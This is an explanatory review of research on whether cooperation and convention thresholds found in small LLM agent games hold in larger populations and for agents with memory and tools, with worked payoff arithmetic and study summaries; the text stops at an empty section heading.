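# Do results from small simulated agent games hold in larger populations and for agents with tools and memory?

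## What do small agent games measure, and what would it mean for a result to transfer?

A small agent game is an experiment in which a few AI agents play a simple game with fixed rules and payoffs while researchers record what the group does. An agent here is a program that chooses actions, now usually with a language model. Most of the games come from economics and social science, where experimenters have used them to study people for decades. Researchers have found that group outcomes among AI agents can change abruptly. For example, cooperation may hold up until a group has slightly too many selfish members, or a whole population may use one name for something until enough agents insist on another.

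Deployed agents differ from the ones in these experiments because they run in larger numbers, many keep notes between conversations, and they can write code, edit files or send messages. A threshold found in a small game (the source setting) transfers if it also holds in a setting with more agents, or with agents that have memory or tools (the target setting). Both "threshold" and "holds" have several meanings in this literature.

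### The agents and the games

The word "agent" covers different things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. According to the textbook, studies of strategic behaviour have typically left out most of the harness and prompted a plain model with a script.

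The method in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) is roughly to list the agent's last five interactions in a prompt before each move, ask the model to predict what the player will do next, and use that prediction as the move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked a model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into Python code, which played without the model. This makes groups of 256 practical and lets a developer read a strategy before releasing it. But the experiment then tests short programs written by a language model, and Willis and colleagues say they do not use "agent" to mean a model with tools.

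Five games account for most of the results.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating would, whatever the other player does, but both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

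In the public goods game, each of n players either keeps one unit of money or puts it into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor k and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. If k is between 1 and n, each contribution raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

In the collective risk game, players again decide whether to contribute. If at least m of them do, the group averts a disaster and everyone receives a benefit. If fewer than m contribute, their contributions are wasted. Each player's best outcome is to hold back while m others contribute.

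In the common pool game, players harvest from a shared stock, such as a forest, that regrows between rounds from whatever they leave. In Willis and colleagues' version, if everyone harvests with restraint, they take half of a full stock and it grows back completely, but if everyone harvests intensively, they take all of it and it never grows back.

In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole population, so any name the population comes to share results from these pairwise encounters.

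The first four games are social dilemmas, or close to it. Each agent is tempted to defect, but all do worse if all defect. The naming game is a coordination problem, with no temptation to defect. The table below shows what one player earns per round in the public goods and collective risk games with four players, using Willis and colleagues' values (k = 2 for the multiplier, a benefit of 2 for averting the disaster, and m = 2).

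| Other players who contribute | Public goods: contribute | Public goods: keep | Collective risk: contribute | Collective risk: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

In the public goods columns, each unit contributed doubles and is split equally among the four players, so in every row a player earns 0.5 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. Yet each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and only 1 if no one does. In the collective risk columns, a player earns more by contributing (2 against 1) only when exactly one other player contributes, because that player's choice then determines whether the group meets its target. The group total is highest, at 10, when exactly two players contribute, falls to 8 when all four do, and is lowest, at 3, when only one does.

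### Four things called a threshold

The jump between the first two rows of the collective risk columns is a threshold that Willis and colleagues wrote into the rules by setting m at half the group. An experiment can show whether agents reach m, but the change in outcomes at m follows arithmetically from the rules.

The other three kinds are findings about behaviour. A composition threshold is the share of selfish or cooperative agents at which group welfare collapses or recovers. For example, Willis and colleagues found that public goods groups from two of three models collapsed when only around 40% of the strategies came from a cooperative prompt. A critical mass is the smallest share of agents committed to a new convention that makes everyone adopt it. In Ashery and colleagues' naming games, it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name.

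A signal threshold is the value of a signal at which agents change what they do. Kundu and colleagues told each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They raised X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time when it got no such message. When told the similarity, six of the nine models went from full defection at 0% to full cooperation, which they reached between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o mixed its moves throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 70% cooperation at 80% similarity and then fell back to zero.

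Kundu and colleagues also calculated the similarity score above which an agent that relies on the score should switch from defecting to cooperating. Suppose that when one player changes its move, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps its move. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point. A player who switches to cooperation gets 2 points with probability b and 0 otherwise, an average of 2b, so it should switch when 2b > 1, or when b is above 50%. If each player gets 3 more points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation gives 5 points, the condition becomes 5b > 1, and the threshold falls to 20%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten should not change the threshold.

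The models roughly followed both predictions. When cooperation brought larger benefits (3 extra points in one variant, 7 in another), three of the five models that Kundu and colleagues retested cooperated almost fully once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Scaling up all the payoffs made no qualitative difference. So "60% to 80%" describes these models with one particular payoff table. Changing the payoffs moved that range even without a third player, memory or tools, although the reasoning behind it seems to have carried over fairly well.

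### Internal, external and construct validity

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) takes its basic definitions from the philosopher Francesco Guala. A result is internally valid if the factor the experimenter credits with an effect did cause it in the experiment. It is externally valid if the same factor causes the effect in a set of other circumstances. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists who run field experiments, uses an older formulation in which those circumstances may differ in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

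For AI systems, the "persons" are agents, and the obvious thing to vary is the model behind the agent. Game experiments need thousands of model calls, so researchers tend to pick cheap models. Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort, and Kundu and colleagues chose most of their models with cost in mind. Even applying these results to larger models from the same companies assumes that they transfer.

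The treatment is whatever the experimenter changes. To make agents selfish, Willis and colleagues put one of four words in the prompt (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish), whereas an agent in a business might become selfish because someone gave it a sales target. The outcome in their games is the total payoff, scaled between the worst and best possible totals; on a real platform it might be downtime or complaints. Settings are everything else, such as the number of agents and the length of play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) acknowledges that its ten-round games may be too short for reputation or forgiveness to appear.

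Because so much can vary, any claim that a game result is externally valid should specify what the result transfers to.

Internal validity can fail in mundane ways. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of an experimenter who runs two conditions at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so any difference between the conditions may come from that setting. It is too early to test whether such a result transfers, because its cause is unknown.

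Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Lin describes a case in which changing the option labels in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. The test was therefore in good part measuring the model's response to the labels.

In both versions of the similarity experiments, it was unclear how the models interpreted the similarity score. Kundu and colleagues first told the models that they were X% similar to their opponent, but dropped this wording when the reasoning traces showed at least three incompatible readings of "similar". Later they told the models which test the score supposedly came from. Two of these tests were random die rolls and random coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone will play. Only two of the five models treated those scores as noise,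 and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. For the other models, the signal threshold may reflect how they respond to a high number labelled "similarity" more than how they reason about a like-minded partner. If so, there is little reason to expect the same threshold when agents have to judge for themselves how alike they are.

Critics of the language-model experiments have also questioned what the naming game measures. An agent that has just scored with a name will nearly always use it again, which they called trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rule for remembering names is a standard part of the game, and that the interesting part is how the population behaves under it: some names win far more often than others even when individual agents start with no preference, and small committed groups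 can overturn a settled name. That answer seems fair, but it narrows the claim to how populations behave under this rule. The results may not hold for agents with a different kind of memory.

### Learning about agents, or about people

Researchers study small agent games with two aims, which require results to transfer to different targets. Some want to know how AI agents themselves behave. Ashery and colleagues, for example, state that they do not treat language models as proxies for human participants. Others want to use models as stand-ins for people because a simulated subject costs almost nothing.

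*General Social Agents* (2025) shows what it takes to test whether a model can stand in for people. The researchers define a space of games that differ in their instructions and parameters, have people play a random sample of them, and compare the people's choices with the model's predictions. Because the sample is random, the model's accuracy on it gives an estimate for the whole space. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models play a game about war, makes a much smaller claim. It offers its method as a way to test intuitions and come up with hypotheses, and does not generalise its results to the behaviour of states.

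Lin sets a higher standard for claiming that a model simulates people than for describing how it behaves. A description requires reliable measurements and sound controls. A claim of simulation also requires a match with human data that holds when the wording and task change. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* has no human experiments under matched conditions, so it leaves open whether the cooperation it reports is human-like.

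In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. If 2% is enough among agents built on a particular model, that model is a poor stand-in for a human crowd. The 2% figure would still be useful to someone who runs a population of those agents, provided that it holds outside the naming game. Most of what follows concerns using game results to predict how agent populations behave, rather than to simulate people.

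### More agents, memory and tools

Three changes separate the small games from the settings in which companies deploy agents.

A simulation can grow in group size n, the number of agents who play one game together, or in population size N, the number of agents in the whole system. Ashery and colleagues ran most of their naming games with N = 24 and some with N = 200, but kept n at two throughout. In one experiment, Willis and colleagues kept N at 512 and compared groups of 4 with groups of 64. A result that holds with 200 agents may therefore have been tested only on agents that meet in pairs.

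In a game, an agent typically sees a history window, which is a fixed number of past rounds, such as the five in the naming game. Persistent memory, by contrast, consists of notes, files or records that outlast one conversation and that the agent reads in later ones. An agent with persistent memory might retaliate for something another agent did last month, or act on a note that was already wrong when the agent wrote it.

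Deployed agents also have tools, which let them act beyond a fixed menu of moves. Willis and colleagues argue for leaving tools out of the game. Their motivating case is a crowd of assistants that share a service with limited capacity, where they say the hard part is deciding how much to take, since operating the service is easy. This argument is plausible if a tool only carries out a choice between restraint and greed, but it seems weaker if the tool adds moves that the game never had, such as writing to the other agents or opening a second account.

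### Four grades of transfer

Kessler and Vesterlund distinguish qualitative external validity, where the direction of an effect holds in new circumstances, from quantitative external validity, where its size does too. They argue that economists claimed only qualitative validity for most laboratory experiments, and that much of the debate over these experiments has attacked quantitative claims that nobody made. For thresholds, it helps to add two grades between these, making four in total.

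The weakest claim of transfer is that the effect has the same direction, so more selfish agents lower welfare in the target as they did in the source. A stronger claim is that the ranking holds, so the model or condition that did best in the small game also does best in the large one. A still stronger claim is that the curve has the same shape, so a collapse that is sudden in the source is also sudden in the target rather than gradual. The strongest claim is that the numbers match, so the collapse comes at the same share of selfish agents in both.

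The direction of a result can hold in a larger population even when its threshold does not, as an invented case shows. Four agents share a common pool. Groups on model A do well with one or two selfish members and collapse with three, while groups on model B already collapse with two. When sixty-four agents with persistent memory share a bigger pool, groups on model A collapse once 15% of the agents are selfish, and groups on model B once 10% are. Model A still tolerates more selfish agents than model B, and the collapse is still sudden. But a platform operator who concluded from the small game that up to half the agents could be selfish, and so let in 30%, would lose the pool.

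With four agents, the selfish share can change only in steps of 25 points, so the small game showed only that the collapse for model A happens at a selfish share somewhere between 50% and 75%.

How much of a result must transfer depends on how it will be used. An argument that selfish instructions do harm needs only the direction of the effect. A developer choosing between A and B needs the ranking. Someone designing an alarm needs the shape of the effect, because an alarm that waits for a gradual decline won't warn of a sudden collapse. Only someone setting a limit on how many selfish agents to admit needs the number itself, and this is how readers are most likely to use a reported threshold.

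A result can meet one grade of transfer without meeting every weaker one. For example, the shape of the curves could transfer without the ranking if both curves still dropped sharply in the larger pool but the models switched ranks.

Kessler and Vesterlund use notation from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman to show why the top grade is so demanding. The outcome is Y = f(X₁, X*), where X₁ is the factor that the experimenter varies and X* is everything else that affects the outcome. For the size of an effect to carry over, f has to be separable in X₁, so that the effect of X₁ does not depend on X*, and Y has to be linear in X₁, so that a given change in X₁ always changes Y by the same amount. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that Y always moves in one direction as X₁ rises and that no change in X* reverses that direction.

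Let Y be group welfare, X₁ the share of selfish agents, and X* the other conditions, such as group size, memory and tools. A threshold breaks the linearity condition by definition, because raising the share of selfish agents by ten percentage points changes welfare a lot near the threshold and very little elsewhere. An average effect is therefore of little use in a new setting. For the result to transfer, the threshold would have to stay at the same share of selfish agents when X* changes, and we can't tell whether it does from a small game that held X* constant.

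Even the direction of an effect may not transfer. In the collective risk game, each extra contributor slightly lowers total welfare, except the one who brings the count up to m, who raises it sharply. Whether adding cooperators helps therefore depends on how many there already are. Claude Haiku 4.5's response to the similarity score rose and then fell, so it has no single direction that could transfer.

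Comparing the direction of results from two studies also assumes that both studies test the same cause. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* shows that even minor design differences between a study and its replication can introduce a discrepancy, and that the problem grows with the number of studies. For example, one study might make an agent selfish by putting the word "selfish" in its prompt, and another by giving it a sales target. Even if both results point the same way, they may be about different causes.

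## Is the small-game result stable in its own setting?

A small game can supply a threshold for other settings only if it consistently produces roughly the same one. Suppose cooperation in a group of ten collapses at four selfish members under one wording of the prompt and at seven under another. We would then not know which number a population of a thousand should reproduce, and a match with either could be luck. A weaker claim, such as that selfish members do harm, might still hold under both wordings. Checking whether the threshold is stable also takes much less compute than running a thousand agents.

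### Rewording the prompt

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much such details matter in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. They gave each agent a short persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent and stay competitive. They wrote this persona in three formats, as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. In separate runs, they kept the prose persona and varied either how they described the game (in standard, moral or risk terms) or how they presented past rounds. They ran each version 30 times on each of four models.

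GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted list. The table below gives the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points of cooperation.

| Model | Persona format changed | Description of the game changed | Presentation of past rounds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
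| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Besides splitting the prose into lines, the bulleted list gave "stay strategic and competitive" a line of its own. But the table had the same line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of rounds with the table, so that line alone can't explain the drop. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly reacted to any of the changes, so testing only that model would have made the result look robust.

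Ye and colleagues also tested whether interaction between agents makes such effects larger. For comparison, they ran each model against four scripted opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random and one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripted opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Interaction also amplified the change for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2, from 10 points to 1. A plausible reason for the amplification is that two agents that are both more willing to defect keep giving each other reasons to do so.

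Going from prose to a table had the opposite effect in GPT-5.2, changing the result by 59 points against the scripts but only 1 point against a copy. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose against the opponent that always cooperates. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest gap possible, and the table persona must have defected in practically every round. It is not obvious why the same persona cooperates with a copy of itself. Someone who screened prompts against scripted opponents would have worried more about the table than about the bullets, even though the bullets matter more when agents play each other.

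The team's other simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation, who could post, repost and reply for 15 rounds. Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets into prose hardly affected what kind of action GPT-5.2 chose (99.7% of choices stayed the same), but its agents interacted more often with those who held opposing views. Stance assortativity, which measures how much agents favour the like-minded beyond what chance would produce, fell by 0.194. In the earlier paper, moving from the least to the most like-minded starting network raised the same measure by 0.145. The layout of the profiles thus had a larger effect than the structure of the network, which is what researchers studying echo chambers would want to learn about. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the layout made no significant difference to this measure.

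Even the estimates of sensitivity may be unstable. Ye and colleagues first reported that GPT-5.2's echo chambers grew stronger when agents saw ten posts instead of five, with assortativity up by 0.030, and that making agents more active had no significant effect. In the later paper, which draws on the same simulation settings, they estimated the effect of the longer feed at 0.001 and found that activity had a clear effect. They changed their statistical tests between the papers, but a different test would not change the estimate itself.

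Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a broader check on twelve small models with downloadable weights in five games. Changing only how the same information was presented shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. Most changes in presentation therefore had little effect, though ten runs per condition may have been too few to detect some effects. The exceptions were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Putting the persona in a table stopped populations of Phi-3 agents from ever agreeing on a shared name, which they had done in 90% of runs before the change.

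Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit for this routinely. Their scheme, TRAILS, separates changes of representation (layout, labels, the order of instructions) from changes of design (the model, the memory, the network, the number of agents). Researchers state their claim and decide in advance which details to vary and how to judge whether the claim holds. They then label it robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. An echo-chamber result that depends on the network is limited in scope, because real networks differ too, but dependence on bullet points counts against the result because they correspond to nothing in a human society.

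This last judgement is less clear when the question is about the agents themselves. Deployed agents do have prompts with bullet points, and an operator could copy the experimenter's prompt word for word. But an agent with tools and stored notes needs a different, longer prompt that describes the tools and includes the notes. A result that does not hold when the prompt changes from prose to bullets is unlikely to hold under this longer prompt.

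### Experiments that the models recognise

Agents may also behave as they do because they know the experiment. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies that use language models to simulate collective human behaviour, and were able to evaluate 34 of them. They looked for six flaws:

- agents that are all alike
- agents that react to figures supplied by the researcher instead of to each other
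- agents without a lasting memory
- prompts that tell agents how to behave
- experiments that the model can identify
- results checked against a theory instead of data on people

By their count 90.7% of the studies had at least one flaw, and only three studies had none.

To measure recognition, Zhou and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. These models are now old, and newer ones probably recognise more of the studies.

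If a model recognises a famous experiment, its behaviour may depend on that resemblance and so may not transfer to other settings. Many textbooks describe the prisoner's dilemma and give advice on how to play it. Two assistants competing for server time may face similar payoffs, but their task doesn't look like the textbook game. If a model cooperated in the game because it recognised the exercise, that reason to cooperate would not apply to sharing server time.

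Zhou and colleagues re-ran five of the experiments with the flaws removed. In one, three agents decide who is a friend and who is an enemy. A theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider predicts that such trios settle into balanced patterns, for example two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed the relationships, 60.7% of trios ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. Some of that drop may have come from agents misjudging who was friends with whom, rather than from failing to recognize the theory.

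A more direct problem is that some prompts tell agents to produce the result being studied. One study of fake news told its agents to show confirmation bias. When Zhou and colleagues deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Models acting as judges flagged 65.3% of the prompts in the audit as steering the agents too much. That figure is probably too high, because the models also flagged ordinary personality descriptions that human experts accepted.

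Recognising a game doesn't always change how a model plays it. Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models whether they knew each game, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. A more direct test is to change the payoffs so that the textbook strategy is no longer the best one. In one such variant of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always the better move. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of rounds one to nine, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary game, because there are no later rounds for it to affect, but in this variant it only lost points.

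Bin Tareaf applied the same idea to the threshold for accepting offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down every offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was near the third of the points below which people conventionally reject. In the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues, thresholds did move roughly as the payoffs required. Those experiments used larger commercial models, which may explain the difference.

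### The right average from the wrong individuals

A stable result can still mislead if only the group average is right. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared agents with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against their neighbours in a network. They put a language model at each of 625 points on a lattice, with four neighbours each on average. They called the moves green and brown to make the game harder to recognise. They tried nine models and kept the version of Llama 4 whose average cooperation came closest to the human average.

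Cooperation fell early and then levelled off among both people and agents. It averaged 36.8% for people and 29.1% for agents, but this rough match is weak evidence because the researchers had picked the model for its average. On the lattice, individual agents were much more alike than individual people, with a standard deviation in cooperation rates of 6.9 points against 17.0. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the standard deviations were close, at 14.8 for agents and 15.8 for people. Agents and people followed different decision rules on both networks. On the lattice, agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

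Populations with the same average cooperation can respond differently to the same change if their agents follow different rules. In an invented example, two populations of 100 agents both average 30% cooperation. In the first, 30 agents always cooperate and 70 never do. In the second, every agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share that cooperated in the previous round. If permanent defectors replace ten randomly chosen agents in each population, the first loses about three cooperators and stays at about 27%. In the second, the other 90 agents respond to the lower share, so cooperation shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 10% after ten rounds and eventually to zero.

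Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested such a change in a control condition where players got new neighbours every round. Among people, average cooperation was 7.6 points lower than on the fixed lattice and 8.3 points lower than on the fixed uneven network. Among agents, it was 5.3 points lower than on the fixed lattice but 4.7 points higher than on the fixed uneven network. So a model that roughly matched people on both fixed networks got the direction of the effect wrong in one of two cases. The researchers plot only one simulated run for the fixed networks, so some of the reversal may be noise. The same risk still arises when a game with four agents stands in for a system with a thousand. If the two reach the same total by different rules, their results may diverge as soon as something changes.

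### Mutual influence or a shared bias

Agents can agree without influencing one another. If they all run on one model and that model favours a particular answer, they will all give that answer. How the agreement arose affects whether it transfers to other settings. A shared bias should appear in populations of any size built on that model, but may disappear with a different model. Agreement through influence depends on who talks to whom and what the agents remember.

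Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tells the two apart by starting groups from different opinions. Agents rate a claim from 0 to 100, see one another's ratings and revise their own over several rounds. If they average each other's views, a group that starts ten points higher should end ten points higher. If the model's own view takes over, every group ends in the same place. Yang writes the final average as

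m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp,

where m₀ is the starting average, p is the answer the model gives on its own, and κ is the weight of that answer. Plotting final against starting averages gives a line with slope 1 − κ, so a slope near 1 points to averaging and a slope near 0 to the model's bias.

On debatable topics such as remote work, all four models in this test had slopes near 1. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude Opus 4.8 had a slope of −0.07, which makes κ about 1. Its groups started at an average of 48, and alone it answers about 2, so the formula predicts a fall of 46 points; the measured fall was 46.2. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents ended about where they had started, even on this claim.

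The end of the scale might have distorted the result, because 2 is almost at the bottom. Yang therefore used facts with answers further up, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71). Groups of Qwen 3.7 Max agents converged on the same value whether they started at 15 or at 90, which the end of the scale can't explain.

However, agents that ignored each other completely would also end where they began and produce a slope of 1, so one also has to check that the agents' opinions moved closer together.

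Names can't be averaged, so the naming game needs a different check. In Bin Tareaf's version, six models settled on a shared name within 50 encounters, the earliest the stopping rule could detect. In the five whose records survived, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty encounters, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were not negotiating, but every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models still converged on a common name, but took 75 to 129 encounters. The models did share a preference for certain names, but they also needed some negotiation, which the common list order had hidden.

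*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes biased agreement to individual bias and conformity acting together, and reports that groups of differing agents are less likely to get locked into it. Ashery and colleagues trace the group preference for certain names in their naming games to the agents' memories, which diverge as the agents interact. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can overturn models' individual preferences, which a shared bias alone could not do. For groups working on a task, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a statistical test that separates agents whose behavior is merely correlated over time from agents whose coordination affects performance.

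### Simple games and isolated mechanisms

Defenders of small games can reply that the games deliberately leave out realistic detail to isolate a mechanism. Zhou and colleagues accept that minimal simulations are valuable for this, and insist on their six principles only for claims about human societies. Some of the flaws also matter less when the subject is AI agents, since a company that runs a thousand copies of one model does have a thousand similar agents.

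This reply answers the charge that the games are unrealistic, but it doesn't excuse instability. If payoffs drive cooperation in a game, bullet points should not move it by 75 points, and when they do, the experimenter has not isolated the effect of the payoffs. Some findings are stable. In Bin Tareaf's study, the finding that agents form a shared name held in at least 80% of the altered conditions in seven models from three families, and it was the only finding to meet that standard. The speed of convergence was less stable. Shuffling the name list made convergence 1.5 to 2.6 times slower in seven of the eight models that Bin Tareaf retested.

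## Why can a cooperation threshold move when the group grows?

A threshold that doesn't change with rewording can still move when the group grows, because adding players changes the payoffs. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each agent therefore has less reason to contribute in the larger group, even though full cooperation still doubles everyone's money.

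### The arithmetic of group size

In the collective risk game, an agent's contribution affects the outcome only if the others are exactly one short of the target. Suppose half the group must contribute and each of the other agents does so with probability one half. In a group of 4, exactly one of the other three must contribute, which has probability 0.375. In a group of 64, exactly 31 of the other 63 must contribute, which has probability of about 0.10. A contribution costs 1 and brings the agent 2 when it decides the outcome, so its expected return is 0.75 in the small group and 0.20 in the large one.

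| Group size | Public goods: return on a contribution of 1 | Collective risk: chance that one agent decides the outcome | Collective risk: chance of meeting the target if each agent contributes with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 52% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.196 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 7% |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.050 | under 0.1% |

In the last column, agents behave the same way whatever the group size, but the outcome still changes. Four agents who each contribute 40% of the time often reach two contributors by luck. Among 256 agents, the actual share stays close to 40%, so the group almost never reaches half. If each agent contributes with probability 0.6 instead, the chance of success rises from 82% in a group of 4 to 96% in a group of 64. As the contribution probability falls, the chance of success therefore declines gradually with four agents but collapses suddenly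 near 50% with 256.

A larger group similarly dilutes the effect of one agent's harvest in the common pool game. If one agent harvests intensively from a full stock while the rest hold back, the next round's stock is 16% lower in a group of 4 and 0.8% lower in a group of 64. In Willis and colleagues' units, that agent gains 2 immediately. If it then returns to restraint, it loses 0.31 in the next round in the group of 4 and 0.016 in the group of 64.

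### What to hold constant

Changing the group size, n, in these games also changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, the individual return is the multiplier divided by n, so as the group grows, either the return falls or the multiplier has to rise. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, call the effect of group size at a fixed individual return a "pure numbers" effect. But with an individual return of 0.30, the multiplier is 1.2 for a group of 4 and 30 for a group of 100, so the larger group has far more to gain from cooperating.

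The relevant comparison depends on the system. Fixing a bug in shared code resembles the case of a fixed individual return, because the fix is worth as much to the agent that makes it whether ten or ten thousand others use the code. A fixed multiplier is the better model when an agent uses less of a service with limited capacity, because all users share the capacity it frees and its own share shrinks as more join.

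In games with a target, the experimenter also chooses whether to require contributions from a fixed share of the group or a fixed number of agents. If two contributors are enough, a group of 64 will meet the target easily, but a single agent's choice will almost never affect whether it does.

The threshold can move even when the share of players needed for success stays fixed. In a stag hunt, hunting stag succeeds only if at least m players do it, while hunting hare has a guaranteed payoff. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), the payoff is 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for hare, so an agent should choose stag if it thinks success is at least 50% likely. The paper gives a formula for how likely each other player must be to choose stag for that to hold. With five players and m = 3, this probability is about 39%. With fifty players and m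 = 30, the same 60% share, it rises to about 58%. It is lower in the small group because the agent is itself one of the three hunters needed, and chance variation in the others' choices can more easily produce the other two.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 and the collective risk target at half the group. For each game, they generated 512 cooperative and 512 selfish strategies per model, all as fixed programs. They then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's strategies, using 200 random draws for every possible mix of cooperative and selfish. Each group played 20 rounds. Each program had access to how many others had cooperated in past rounds, but not which ones.

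The table below shows how welfare depended on the share of strategies that came from a cooperative prompt.

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collapse at about 40% | Collapse at about 40%, almost to the minimum | Good welfare even at 0% |
| Collective risk | High welfare from about 40% | High welfare from about 45% | High welfare from about 50% |
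| Common pool | High welfare at 100% in all group sizes; mostly selfish groups do worse as they grow | Same pattern as Claude | Good welfare at any share in groups of 4; only half the possible welfare at 100% in groups of 64 |

In the collective risk game, mostly selfish groups also deteriorated faster as they grew, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Groups with mostly cooperative strategies contributed more than the target required, and the excess was wasted.

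The common pool results are the clearest failure of transfer, because even the ranking of the models changed with group size. Gemini's strategies were the most robust of the three with four agents, but with 64, even its cooperative strategies could not preserve the stock, while those of the other two models could. A developer who chose a model based on the four-agent games would have picked the wrong one for a large group.

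The programs' rules can cause cooperation to collapse suddenly. Willis and colleagues print the most typical public goods program for each model and prompt. GPT's cooperative program contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its selfish program withholds for two rounds, then contributes if at least half of the others have kept contributing, and withholds again in the last round. In a group of 64 with 32 copies of each program, everyone contributes from the third round to the nineteenth, but with 31 cooperative copies and 33 selfish ones, nobody contributes after the first round.

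Both of these programs use shares of the group, so the pair would also collapse just below half in a group of 4. The real groups contained many different programs, some of them more forgiving, which probably explains why GPT's groups didn't collapse until about 40%. Other programs use absolute numbers. Claude's typical selfish program may contribute once two others have, which means two of the three other members in a group of 4 but two of 63 in a group of 64. It also contributes less often when few others do, which limits the effect. Still, a rule with a fixed number can make the threshold depend on group size, even if this was unintended.

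### Imitation and the protection of small groups

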